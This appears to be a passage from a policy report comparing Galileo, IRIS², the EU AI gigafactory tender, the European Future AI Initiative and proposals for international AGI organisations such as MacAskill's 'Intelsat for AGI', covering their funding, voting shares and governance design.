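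Better management would probably not have saved the concession, because people would still not have paid for a signal they already had for free. But it could have revealed the problem earlier. If the EU had estimated the cost of buying Galileo publicly and talked frankly with a few investors about revenue, it might have saved several years.

### Public funding and a single buyer

The EU decided in 2007 to pay for the whole system and own it. The Commission proposed €3.4 billion for Galileo and EGNOS from 2007 to 2013, according to MundoGEO's *Galileo commission proposes practical measures to ensure the programmes future* (2007). The Commission became programme manager, and ESA bought the equipment on its behalf.

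In July 2008 the Commission invited companies to compete for six separate packages, including satellites, launches and two parts of the ground system. This restored some of the competition lost in the merger. In January 2010 the German company OHB beat Astrium, the much larger space division of EADS, to win the order for the first 14 operational satellites.

Galileo still missed its new target date of 2013. Its first public services began in December 2016, more than eight years later than originally planned. A fault in its ground infrastructure interrupted them for about a week in July 2019. Most new smartphones now use Galileo alongside GPS, and Europe has the independent signal its governments wanted.

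Galileo never brought in the expected revenue. In 2018 the EU decided to offer free the high-accuracy signal it had once intended to sell, and that service began in January 2023. A public owner can justify the expense by the benefit to the whole economy, whereas a private operator would have lost one of its main sources of income.

*Co-evolution of governance mechanisms and coopetition in public-private projects* (Rouyre, Fernandez and Estrada, 2024) uses Galileo as a case study of how organisations manage partners who are also competitors. The satellite manufacturers had to exchange technical information to make their parts fit, but feared that this would help their rivals in other markets. They also disagreed with ESA about the project's purpose. ESA wanted a public service, while the manufacturers doubted that its plan to sell services would be profitable in the long run.

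The researchers found that Galileo had at first handled these relationships separately and badly. The manufacturers relied too much on trust in dealing with one another and had too little protection in their contracts. ESA and the manufacturers, by contrast, relied so heavily on contracts that neither side understood the other well, and each came to suspect the other of opportunism. *How project governance helps navigate public-private ‘coopetition’ tensions*, the researchers' own summary on johansen.se, reports that the arrangement that worked better put one public body in the lead and combined contracts with informal cooperation.

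Companies that would not give sensitive information to a competitor gave it to ESA, which passed on only what each partner needed, according to the University of Montpellier's *Galileo, Copernicus, Cleansky, IRIS²*. Europa's engineers had no such intermediary in the 1960s, when each government guarded the details of its own rocket stage.

The study covers only one project, and Galileo's funding and management changed at about the same time. Full public funding ended the argument over who would bear the risk, so central leadership may explain only part of what followed.

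### Partnerships with a paying customer

Galileo damaged the reputation of public-private partnerships in space, but others have worked. *The Development of Public-Private Partnerships in the European Satcom Sector* (Nardon, 2011) reports a fair number of successes in Europe, especially in Earth observation and military communications. In Germany, for example, Astrium paid part of the cost of the radar satellite TerraSAR-X, launched in June 2007, and received the right to sell its images.

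The European Court of Auditors compared Galileo with Skynet, the British military communications system, which a private company ran under a similar contract. Skynet used more familiar technology and had a record of operations. The company also dealt with a single government department that had experience of such contracts. Above all, the Ministry of Defence was certain to use the system and provided a secure basic income, so the company did not have to create a market first, although it still had risks to manage.

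The auditors did not rule out a later concession for Galileo, but they advised the EU to find out first what it could sell.

### IRIS²: a second concession

The EU continued to look for private partners, first for another satellite network and more recently for its AI gigafactories. On 16 December 2024 the Commission signed a 12-year concession with SpaceRISE, a group made up of the satellite operators SES of Luxembourg, Eutelsat of France and Hispasat of Spain. The concession is for IRIS², a network of communications satellites for governments, armed forces, emergency services and commercial customers.

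IRIS² is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. According to Gândul's *Europa își construiește propriul Starlink*, the Ukrainian army reported in October 2026 that Starlink had stopped working on terminals moving faster than 160 km/h, including those on drones. The service later returned in part, and it was unclear who had ordered the restriction.

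The partners signed the concession before settling all the details. In December 2025 SpaceRISE asked suppliers for proposals for 272 satellites in low orbit, which would work with 18 in medium orbit. The target dates were 2030 for the first government services and 2031 for the complete network, according to Advanced Television's *IRIS2 starts RFP phase* (2026). SpaceRISE must also pass at least 30 per cent of the concession's value to smaller companies outside the group.

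Negotiations on the design, price and private investment ran from January to August 2026. ESA's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances* reports that the final agreement added 66 satellites for defence and emergency services, for a total of 348. The first launches should take place by 2029.

The division of IRIS2's cost changed considerably between April and August. *Europe's IRIS2 responsibilities revealed* (Forrester, 2026) gives the contributions expected as of April, and *EU Commission signs IRIS2 contracts* (Advanced Television, 2026) gives those in the August agreement. The Galileo figures are from the 2000 plan.

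| | Galileo plan | IRIS², April 2026 | IRIS², August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money (€ billion) | 1.8 | about 6.5 | 11.6 |
| Private money (€ billion) | 1.5 | up to 4.4 | up to 4.0 |
| Private share | 46% | up to 40% | up to 26% |

The public contribution rose by about €5 billion in four months, while the maximum private contribution fell by €0.4 billion. Costs rose at least partly because the EU ordered a larger and tougher network, but the total budget grew by more than 40 per cent while the number of satellites in the main network grew by less than a quarter. The April figures were provisional and may not have covered exactly the same items, but the public still paid for the whole increase.

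IRIS² deals with the risk of low demand much better than Galileo did. Customers already pay for satellite communications, and SpaceRISE's members are companies that sell them. Governments want a secure service under European control, and public money covers about three-quarters of the investment. The operators also receive commercial rights in return for their investment. Hispasat, for instance, has promised up to €600 million and can sell capacity in regions where it already has customers. Commercial customers may still prefer Starlink, which has a head start of years.

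The operators also have more influence over what they will run. SES ordered the 18 medium-orbit satellites from OHB itself, under a contract worth almost €1 billion. Eutelsat is responsible for the main low-orbit part, and Airbus will build its first layer in Toulouse, at the plant that makes satellites for Eutelsat's existing OneWeb network, according to ECO's *Airbus inicia produção dos satélites para a IRIS 2 da União Europeia* (2026). This technology is more familiar than Galileo's clocks were in 2005. ESA supervises development and testing, but it does not hand the operators a finished design. In its announcement, ESA mentioned an agreed target price but did not explain who pays if the satellites cost more, so it is harder to tell how much of the design risk the operators bear.

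Liability should also be easier to manage, because the operators will have contracts with their customers and can agree on limits in advance. This is impossible with the anonymous users of a free navigation signal.

Competition is still weak. SpaceRISE brings together Europe's three leading satellite operators, so the EU could not easily threaten to give the concession to another European group. Manufacturers face more competition, since OHB, Airbus, Thales Alenia Space and the Belgian newcomer Aerospacelab are all involved.

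National interests also remain in IRIS², but the partners divided the work before the main orders were placed. SES leads the medium-orbit part, Eutelsat most of the low-orbit part, and Hispasat the ground system and a smaller layer in very low orbit. The ground system alone has a budget of more than €1.6 billion, while Hispasat is investing at most €600 million. Spain has also announced between €1.6 billion and €2 billion of national spending linked to IRIS². This spending should keep Spain committed, but it also means a company can benefit from public contracts even if few customers use the finished network.

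By late 2026 the project had moved from negotiation to manufacturing contracts. In September ESA also signed 18 contracts with 80 industrial partners for the very low layer (SatNews, *ESA Signs 18 Contracts with 80 Industrial Partners to Advance Next-Phase IRIS²*, 2026). None of the satellites is in orbit yet, and some of the public money must come from the EU's 2028–2034 budget. Euronews' *Europe’s satellite sovereignty ambitions face EU funding test* (2026) described the end of the current budget cycle as a test of the EU's plans. Poland and Hungary have together promised almost €1.2 billion of their own.

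Germany is planning a separate military network of more than 100 satellites, at a cost of €8–10 billion. It hopes to have up to 40 working in 2029, before IRIS² offers a full service. If Germany's armed forces send most of their traffic over their own satellites, SpaceRISE will lose business from one of its largest potential government customers and depend more on commercial users, who can choose Starlink instead.

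## Europe's AI gigafactories and the European Future AI Initiative

The EU and its member states plan to sign contracts for part of the computing time at Europe's AI gigafactories before construction starts, so the companies that build them will have a guaranteed customer, unlike Galileo's investors. In a separate project, seven governments announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory in Paris, on 2 December 2026. Both projects are at an early stage, with the gigafactory tender still open and EFAI yet to choose a director.

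### From a "CERN for AI" to a contract for computing time

In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for gigafactories and called the plan "akin to a CERN for AI", according to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025). At the time, the Commission expected four sites with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips each. The comparison no longer fits well. CERN's members fund and run their laboratory together, whereas consortia made up largely of private companies will build and run the gigafactories, and public authorities will buy some of the computing time.

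The main buyer is EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that the EU set up in 2018 to provide Europe with shared supercomputers. Its members are the EU, more than 30 European states and several industry associations. On its Governing Board, the Commission holds half the votes on the EU's behalf and the states share the other half, so neither side can outvote the other. Since the January 2026 amendment, EuroHPC has also been able to buy time on gigafactories that it does not own.

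The Governing Board will choose the winners after independent experts and a financial institution have assessed the bids. In answers written before the tender opened, EuroHPC JU said that member states would have no role in evaluation or selection. One reason is EU law on state aid, which restricts government subsidies to selected companies. In the same answers, EuroHPC JU told governments not to discuss the content of a bid with any particular consortium.

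This will be difficult in Spain, where the national and Catalan governments belong to the bidding consortium, along with Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing. If the bid succeeds, the Spanish government will be selling computing time, buying it and sitting on the board of the body that awarded the contract. The tender allows public bodies to take part, and the experts' ranking offers some protection. But the conflict of interest resembles the one at Intelsat, where many of the owners also regulated its competitors.

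### What the tender offers

EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide for up to seven projects in two sizes, called lots, and for two phases of construction. They measure capacity against the H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

| | Medium sites (lot 1) | Large sites (lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
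| Minimum capacity in phase 1 | 25,000 H100s | 40,000 H100s |
| Minimum capacity in phase 2 | 75,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| EU money per project in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per project in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Maximum EU money for the lot | €2 billion | €3 billion |

Bidders are expected to install newer chips, which may each do the work of several H100s. If each chip were four times as fast as an H100, a large site would need only 25,000. JUPITER, the most powerful of the EU's existing "AI factories", has a capacity of about 24,000 H100s. Seven gigafactories at their minimum size would have a combined capacity of 600,000 H100s, or 25 times as much.

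The states must at least match the EU's contribution, which is how the Commission arrives at a public total of up to €10 billion. A large site could therefore receive €400 million of public money in phase 1 and €1.6 billion in phase 2. However, the EU may not pay more than 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. To receive the EU's full €1 billion, a consortium would have to spend almost €6 billion on equipment:

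€1 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ €5.9 billion

EuroHPC expects a gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion. Even if a consortium spent €5 billion on computing equipment alone, the EU could contribute only €850 million. The headline amounts are therefore maximums, and a cheaper site will receive less.

With matching money from the states, public buyers would normally pay the equivalent of up to 34 per cent of the equipment cost, in instalments over five years. Payments would start only when the site has passed a technical audit and opened. The consortium has up to 18 months to reach that point and must raise the construction money itself. In its earlier answers, EuroHPC had planned to let bidders choose an upfront payment towards the equipment instead. Paying for computing time protects the public if a site opens late or never opens, but it leaves investors with more of the risk.

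This also changes the meaning of the Commission's other headline figure, at least €20 billion of private investment. Most of the public money arrives after construction, so the companies cannot use it to buy the first chips. But they can show the contract to a bank, which should be more willing to lend against a guaranteed income. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, describes the joint purchase as a "strong public anchor" for private investment.

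### How much of the public money is certain

The EU has firmly committed only the first €1 billion of its €5 billion. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034 and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. For a large site, the firm public funding, including the state's share, is €400 million, or €80 million a year for five years. That total is at most a tenth of the estimated cost of a complete gigafactory.

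Consortia can limit the risk by building in stages, because the 12-month deadline for phase 2 starts only when the new money is available. But they still need to plan the site and secure electricity for its full size. A large site's computing equipment must eventually be able to draw at least 150 megawatts, compared with an indicative 20–50 megawatts in phase 1.

Eighteen member states, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Each state promises money for a site on its own territory and owes nothing if no consortium wins there, although it may still buy computing time elsewhere. Most of the 18 governments may end up paying nothing unless several of the winning projects cross borders.

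As with fair return, a government can tell its parliament that the money will support a project at home. But here, paying does not entitle a country to a gigafactory, because the EU's money goes to the highest-scoring bids. This should produce better sites than sharing them out by nationality. It may also make governments slower to commit, since they must budget for a site they may not get.

The public buyers will use half of their computing time at medium sites, and 60 per cent at large ones, for managed systems where researchers and developers can train and adapt their own models. The rest will go to ready-made AI services, mainly for public administrations and small companies. For exceptionally demanding work, such as training a large model, the buyers can request an undivided block of computing power, but the operator only has to do its best to provide one. That is a weak guarantee for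 a programme that von der Leyen introduced as a way to develop "the most advanced very large models", because computing power divided into small allocations can support many companies without enabling any of them to train such a model.

### American chips and European control

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in December 2025 that Europe could not yet design and make the chips the gigafactories need and would buy them abroad (Orru, 2025, *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*). After a trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain hardware. Such letters usually express a plan rather than a binding promise to deliver.

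A European data centre would therefore still depend on American suppliers and on the US government allowing exports. Von der Leyen said in Paris that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The European Commission argues that predictable demand from the gigafactories will encourage European companies to design, and later manufacture, AI processors. But the tender only encourages bidders to consider European chips, while it expects European-controlled software to be running within four years of a site's opening.

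The rules on who runs a site are stricter. The coordinator that leads each consortium does not count as European-controlled if a foreign company can veto its decisions or controls it through financial links, even without owning a majority. Critical operations must take place in the EU, and the site's own data must stay there, subject to European law.

In a March 2026 letter, two German AI associations asked EuroHPC to go further and exclude any consortium in which large non-European cloud companies held a dominant position (KI Bundesverband, 2026). The requirement for a European coordinator partly meets this request. However, the tender lets global cloud companies rent capacity in a gigafactory and sell their own services from it, and most of the sovereignty conditions need not apply to those services.

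EuroHPC has a commercial reason for this exception. Large cloud companies can fill a new site quickly, while European start-ups may take years to need so much capacity. The site must screen all users, including the cloud companies' customers, and a public oversight body must approve access for foreign organisations that raise security concerns. But the more capacity American cloud companies rent, the less a gigafactory will reduce Europe's dependence on them.

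### Why the deadlines moved

An informal call in 2025, held before companies had to make firm offers, drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* gives the number as 76, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. The proposals did not commit anyone to spend money.

The Commission planned to open the formal tender in December 2025. Virkkunen then postponed it to January or February because officials were still working on the legal framework, and she expected the procedure to finish by the summer. EuroHPC opened the tender at the end of July, with a deadline of 12 November for both lots.

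On 22 October the news agency Europa Press reported a new deadline of 3 December. Its sources said the Commission had moved the date because it had received no bids, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The absence of bids does not necessarily mean that companies lacked interest, because three weeks remained before the earlier deadline and companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

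On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027. It explained in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Large sites kept the December deadline at first, but El Derecho, a Spanish legal publication, has since reported an extension to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare.

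The official explanation is plausible. Under the amended regulation, states had to promise their contributions before the tender opened. EuroHPC had said in earlier answers that a state without an approved budget could make a provisional promise, but had to make a firm one six weeks before bids were due. Under the original deadline, states would have had to make firm promises by 1 October, before many parliaments vote on the next year's budget. With the February deadline, that date becomes 24 December.

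Late state commitments also delay the bidders, because a consortium needs to know how much computing time its government will buy before it can calculate a price or negotiate a loan. The governments and the bidders may therefore have needed more time for the same reason.

These delays cause problems for the bidders. České Radiokomunikace, which is building the largest Czech data centre near Prague, wants to expand it into a gigafactory. Jan Kavalírek, who handles the project's regulatory side, told Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional. The company already has agreements with Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts of capacity. With the November change, EuroHPC also discarded all drafts and bids already in its system and asked for them again, which inconvenienced anyone who had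 started early.

Lupa.cz also complains that the Commission has halved its planned investment from €20 billion to €10 billion. The comparison may exaggerate the cut, because the Commission said it would "mobilise" the original €20 billion, and EU institutions often use that word for totals that include private investment.

The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027, but it will have little time to evaluate medium-site bids that arrive in February. If EuroHPC signs contracts in mid-2027, the last sites could open at the end of 2028. Further delay could put the firm €1 billion at risk as well, because it comes from an EU budget that ends in 2027.

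### Will companies invest, and will anyone use the sites?

Supporters of the gigafactories point to Europe's small share of the world's AI computing capacity. Europe has about 5 per cent and the United States about 75 per cent, according to UA.News' *Dublin declaration on developing sovereign AI in the EU presented*, which took the figures from Deutsche Welle. Virkkunen calls access to computing on this scale a strategic necessity.

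The shortage is real, but investors may not pay to end it. In September 2025 Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, tried to find out where the private money would come from. A Commission spokesperson pointed to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of about 70 companies that had pledged €150 billion. The group said its investors were ready but gave no details. The gigafactory bids will be a much better test of whether investors will pay, because each consortium has to explain how it will finance its site.

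Demand should be less of a problem than it was for Galileo, since customers already pay for AI computing. It is less clear whether they will choose a new European operator over an American cloud company with more software, more locations and lower costs. The tender allows a site to start with only a few large customers but calls for a plan to attract a wider European clientele later. The public contracts cannot fill a gigafactory on their own, but they can provide a steady income while the operator looks for other users, if the EU finds the money for phase 2.

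### The European Future AI Initiative

A gigafactory provides computing power to researchers who work elsewhere, whereas EFAI will employ its own researchers. The official communiqué, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), lists the founders as the Commission, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. All of these countries except Luxembourg and the Netherlands are also taking part in the gigafactory purchase.

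According to the Lebanese news site Libnanews, the states will pool their computing capacity by setting up a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), an EU legal form for joint digital projects. The consortium will own the laboratory, a non-profit company that will recruit researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. Other states may join later.

The founders want the laboratory to do research that is too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for most investors. Possible subjects include new training methods, simulation, tools for scientific discovery and "world models", which predict how a physical scene will change after an action. EFAI is therefore not trying to build a European version of the leading chatbots.

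The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The Polish newspaper Super Express attributes the whole pledge to AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz. Libnanews describes them only as two of the founding partners and notes that the communiqué does not specify how much cash the laboratory will receive.

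That omission matters because a laboratory cannot pay salaries with computing time. In-kind contributions also have to be priced, as ITER's members found with their reactor parts. A company may value an hour on its own machines at the full commercial rate, although spare capacity costs it much less to provide. AMD would also benefit if European researchers got used to writing software for its chips.

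The seven states are considering a contribution of 100 million GPU hours a year for five years. A GPU is the type of processor that runs most AI models, and one GPU hour is one processor working for an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the offer equals about 11,400 processors running without a break:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

If they are similar to H100s, that is just under half of JUPITER or about 11 per cent of one large gigafactory. It would still be a lot of computing power for a new research laboratory. An experiment using 10,000 GPUs for 30 days would take 7.2 million GPU hours, so the annual allowance would cover nearly 14 such experiments, but only if a single site could provide 10,000 GPUs at once. If the hours are spread over several national supercomputers that are busy with other work, the laboratory could run thousands of small experiments but perhaps none of the largest.

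The governments have not said which sites will provide the hours or how much each country will give. They have not yet completed their national procedures for joining the consortium. An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research topics and the rules for sharing public computing time. The committee's members include Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network in Germany and Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS.

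The founders have not settled who may use the results, either. They want open science but hope the laboratory will lead to new companies. The communiqué does not specify licences for the laboratory's findings, models or model weights. If the laboratory publishes everything, American and Chinese companies can use the work for free. If it reserves the best results for its partners, European taxpayers will have helped pay for research that other European companies cannot use.

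Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, argues that the next AI breakthroughs should originate in Europe, not just be used there. The think tank CFG made a similar case for an earlier Franco-German plan, the European Frontier AI Initiative, which was supposed to start in the first quarter of 2026. CFG said European policy lacked sovereign frontier research, but that the initiative would need a clear mission, security measures, quick decision-making and leaders with both technical and political skill to succeed.

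EFAI's small budget is a reason to doubt its prospects. Its announced resources are worth perhaps a quarter of the cost of one gigafactory, and private AI companies spend far more. A small laboratory can still make an important discovery, especially if it tries methods that those companies neglect. But if progress continues to depend on very large training runs, EFAI will need a bigger partner to develop its ideas, and that partner may well be American.

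EFAI should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The organisers plan to announce more contributors at that point. Before then, they have to create the consortium and the laboratory, appoint a director and turn the GPU hours under study into reserved machine time.

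## Proposals for an international organisation to build advanced AI

The founders of EFAI do not expect it to compete with the leading American companies at building the most capable AI models. Several researchers have proposed much larger international bodies that would compete. No group of governments has adopted any of these plans, and most are outlines by one or two authors. The plans differ most in the role of the United States, which would lead some of the organisations and have no part in others.

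### Intelsat for AGI

In a March 2025 study for the research group Forethought, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar presented early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build advanced AI. They argue that it shows governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value, and that the leading country can gain by sharing it. A joint AI project could give the United States money and talent from its allies and make its lead more acceptable abroad. The allies would get access to the technology and some say over it through weighted voting and supermajority requirements.

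MacAskill and Hadshar also attribute Intelsat's quick start to its few founders and interim terms, but accept that an AI organisation may take longer to negotiate because America's allies now have more to bargain with. The United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for the most advanced chip-making machines and on TSMC in Taiwan for the chips. Allies may use this leverage to get better terms, but they may also hold out longer for them.

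Their last lesson is that founders can influence which version of a technology becomes dominant. The American government used Intelsat to promote satellites that could serve poorer countries, and an AI organisation could likewise fund useful applications and forbid dangerous ones.

The study claimed only that Intelsat would be a promising design for an international AGI project, not that such a project was a good idea. MacAskill went further in January 2026, when Forethought published his draft treaty for an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI". He tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable. He wants one developer to have at least a short monopoly, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

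The treaty would count a system as AGI only if it could do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty would be provisional, with lasting terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

MacAskill proposes nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share secret intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, have companies that the chip industry needs. He leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later, although this gives the home of the chipmaker TSMC no founder's rights. He excludes China as a founder because he presumes that the United States would refuse to accept it.

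The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Countries that stayed outside but accepted its limits on training would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that refused.

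### Who could pass a decision

The United States would own 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent, half divided equally and half by population. The organisation would sell the other 23 per cent in stages to countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds. These include the choice of developer, limits on the aims that the AI may have, the release of a model and changes to the treaty. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 points:

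66.7 − 52 = 14.7

The other founders hold 15 points, so it would need almost all of them or some of the other shareholders. But a company's shares carry no votes, and unsold shares presumably carry none either. If the organisation counts only the shares that can vote, the American percentage rises:

| Shares that carry votes | Total points | US share of votes | Needed for a two-thirds decision |
|---|---|---|---|
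| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | US and 14.7 points from others |
| All except the 23 points for sale | 77 | 67.5% | US alone |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | US alone |

The United States has 52 voting points and major decisions need two-thirds of the vote, so it can pass them alone until there are more than 78 voting points. If the 10 reserved points carry votes, it loses this power once other countries buy slightly more than 1 of the 23 points on sale. If the reserved points do not carry votes, other countries must buy more than 11. A non-voting reserve seems closer to the draft, which lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, not of good standing.

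This matters most at the beginning, when the organisation would have sold few shares but would choose its developer and set the first limits on its models. The United States could also prolong its advantage by turning away willing new members, because that counts as a major decision.

Counting all 100 points, whether or not their holders could vote, would create the opposite problem. If only the founders voted, the United States would need 14.7 of the other founders' 15 points, and any other founder with more than a third of a point could block it.

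MacAskill's summary of the proposal includes a better safeguard, which the text of the draft treaty omits. A major decision would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), so any four could block it. Intelsat's interim agreement offers another solution. It required a decision to have a fixed number of votes more than the largest member held, a rule that does not depend on how many shares remain unsold.

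### Kill switches and divided weights

The summary contains two physical safeguards against an American takeover that are also missing from the treaty text. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If any founder could use the switches alone, New Zealand could stop a project that had cost its partners hundreds of billions of dollars, but if all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown. MacAskill suspects that Washington would reject the switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips, but the other founders could not then stop the American ones.

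The organisation would also encrypt the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them so that six founders had to cooperate to unlock them. This can be done with a curve that takes six points to determine, just as a straight line takes two. If the curve contains the key and each founder holds a different point on it, any six founders can work out the key. Five learn nothing about it, because infinitely many such curves pass through their five points.

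This protects weights in storage, but the organisation has to unlock them to run the model. Half of its data centres would be in the United States, which could copy the unlocked weights as soon as the other founders agreed to use the model, unless the chips kept the weights hidden.

### The training threshold

Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications) outside the organisation without its approval. Inspectors would check that an approved model did not gain the ability to automate much of AI research.

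MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ operations would let a developer use almost fifty times as much computing power as OpenAI's GPT-4 needed, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, without asking for approval. The limit is also ten times higher than 10²⁶ operations, which according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* has become a standard level above which governments look more closely at a training run.

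A lower limit would help only for a time, because better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. Suppose that the requirement falls by two-thirds every year. After two years, a model that once needed 10²⁷ operations needs about a ninth as many:

10²⁷ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶

The organisation would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power and supervise more and more companies and universities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that people will eventually be able to develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. No such limit would work then.

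Under MacAskill's proposal, the organisation could change the threshold as methods improve. His list of major decisions does not include this change, so a simple majority might be enough. The United States could then lower the threshold to stop an ally's laboratory, or raise it to exempt its own companies.

A rule based on what a model can do would suit the purpose better, but developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, when thieves could already steal it. The organisation could combine a low threshold for reporting training runs with stricter duties for models that show dangerous abilities. Controlling chips would still matter, because developers need them for experiments as well as for the final training run.

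### MacAskill's own doubts

MacAskill describes the proposal as unfinished work that he does not plan to continue, and he is almost certain that many details are wrong. He worries that an international project would be more bureaucratic than well-regulated private companies and would concentrate too much power by comparison. He has also become more hesitant since he first wrote it, because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe and that AI will speed up its own development less than he feared.

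His case for American participation has a further weakness. Allies could threaten to withhold chip-making machines or start a rival project, though he admits that many such threats seem unlikely today. He replies that weak threats may be enough, because the treaty requires little of the United States. But such a treaty also gives allies little protection from the United States.

### "CERN for AI"

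People use "CERN for AI" to describe very different projects, including the EU's gigafactories. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts and proposes comparing them using Porter's five forces. This business strategy method assesses how much pressure an organisation faces from existing competitors, possible new ones, substitutes for its product, suppliers and customers.

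Such an analysis would probably be discouraging for a laboratory that trains frontier models. The laboratory would compete with rich companies for the same researchers and buy chips from a supplier with plenty of other customers. Its members could instead use a commercial model or download a free one. CERN has few of these problems because companies don't sell particle physics research. A laboratory for AI safety research would be in a better position, since companies have less reason to pay for findings that help everyone.

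*Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory. The first members would be states in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, along with trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. These members would keep ultimate control, while two boards of independent experts would check whether the laboratory was following its mission and how it scaled up and deployed its work. Later members could join at different tiers, which would limit their access to sensitive technology. CERN's members, by contrast, have equal votes and publish their results.

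Lawyers who studied the plan on the think tank's behalf recommended setting up the laboratory as a joint undertaking. The EU already knows how to create one, but the Galileo Joint Undertaking had the same legal form and very little authority. So the members would still have to give control over the budget and the design to the laboratory's management.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, describes a plan in which leading developers and countries combine their efforts. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he compares present AI development to a world in which every building has only one builder, who lacks the time and skills to make it safe. He is not sure that combining efforts is the right overall plan. If only one organisation built advanced AI, it would also have no other organisation's work to compare with its own. Rendall and colleagues write that an international monopoly on advanced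 AI research faces some of the obstacles that have long hindered plans for international control of atomic energy.

### A partnership led by the United States

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes an explicitly American-led project in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It would bring together the US government, its allies and leading companies. The allies would include Britain, several EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Taiwan. Possible corporate partners include Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic.

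The allies would probably have no votes. Belfield expects the US government to consult them and then decide, because it would not accept deadlock or the risk of losing a vote. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, object later, and leave if they were still dissatisfied. But leaving would be a weak threat once they had paid, since the trained models and the data centres would stay in the United States.

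Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, which has one main contractor and subcontractors in several countries. Its partners fall into three tiers based on their contributions, and the tier affects how much technology they receive and how soon they get the aircraft. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The partnership would start with a pilot, in which it would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, like an anchor customer, and use them to train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, the members would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger model. CERN has grown similarly, one accelerator at a time. Later, chip companies could sell their best products first, or even exclusively, to the partnership. Other companies could then keep working on smaller models but would have to join the partnership to work at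 the frontier.

Belfield ranks this plan against private development and a project run by the United States alone. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and preventing misuse. He ranks it second on security, behind the US project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

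Every additional member adds another possible source of leaks. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the American atomic bomb project, was a British citizen. Belfield would keep the computers in the United States and have its security agencies protect them. Full protection against foreign spies could also require windowless offices, citizens-only hiring and a ban on personal devices, which would slow research and put off recruits.

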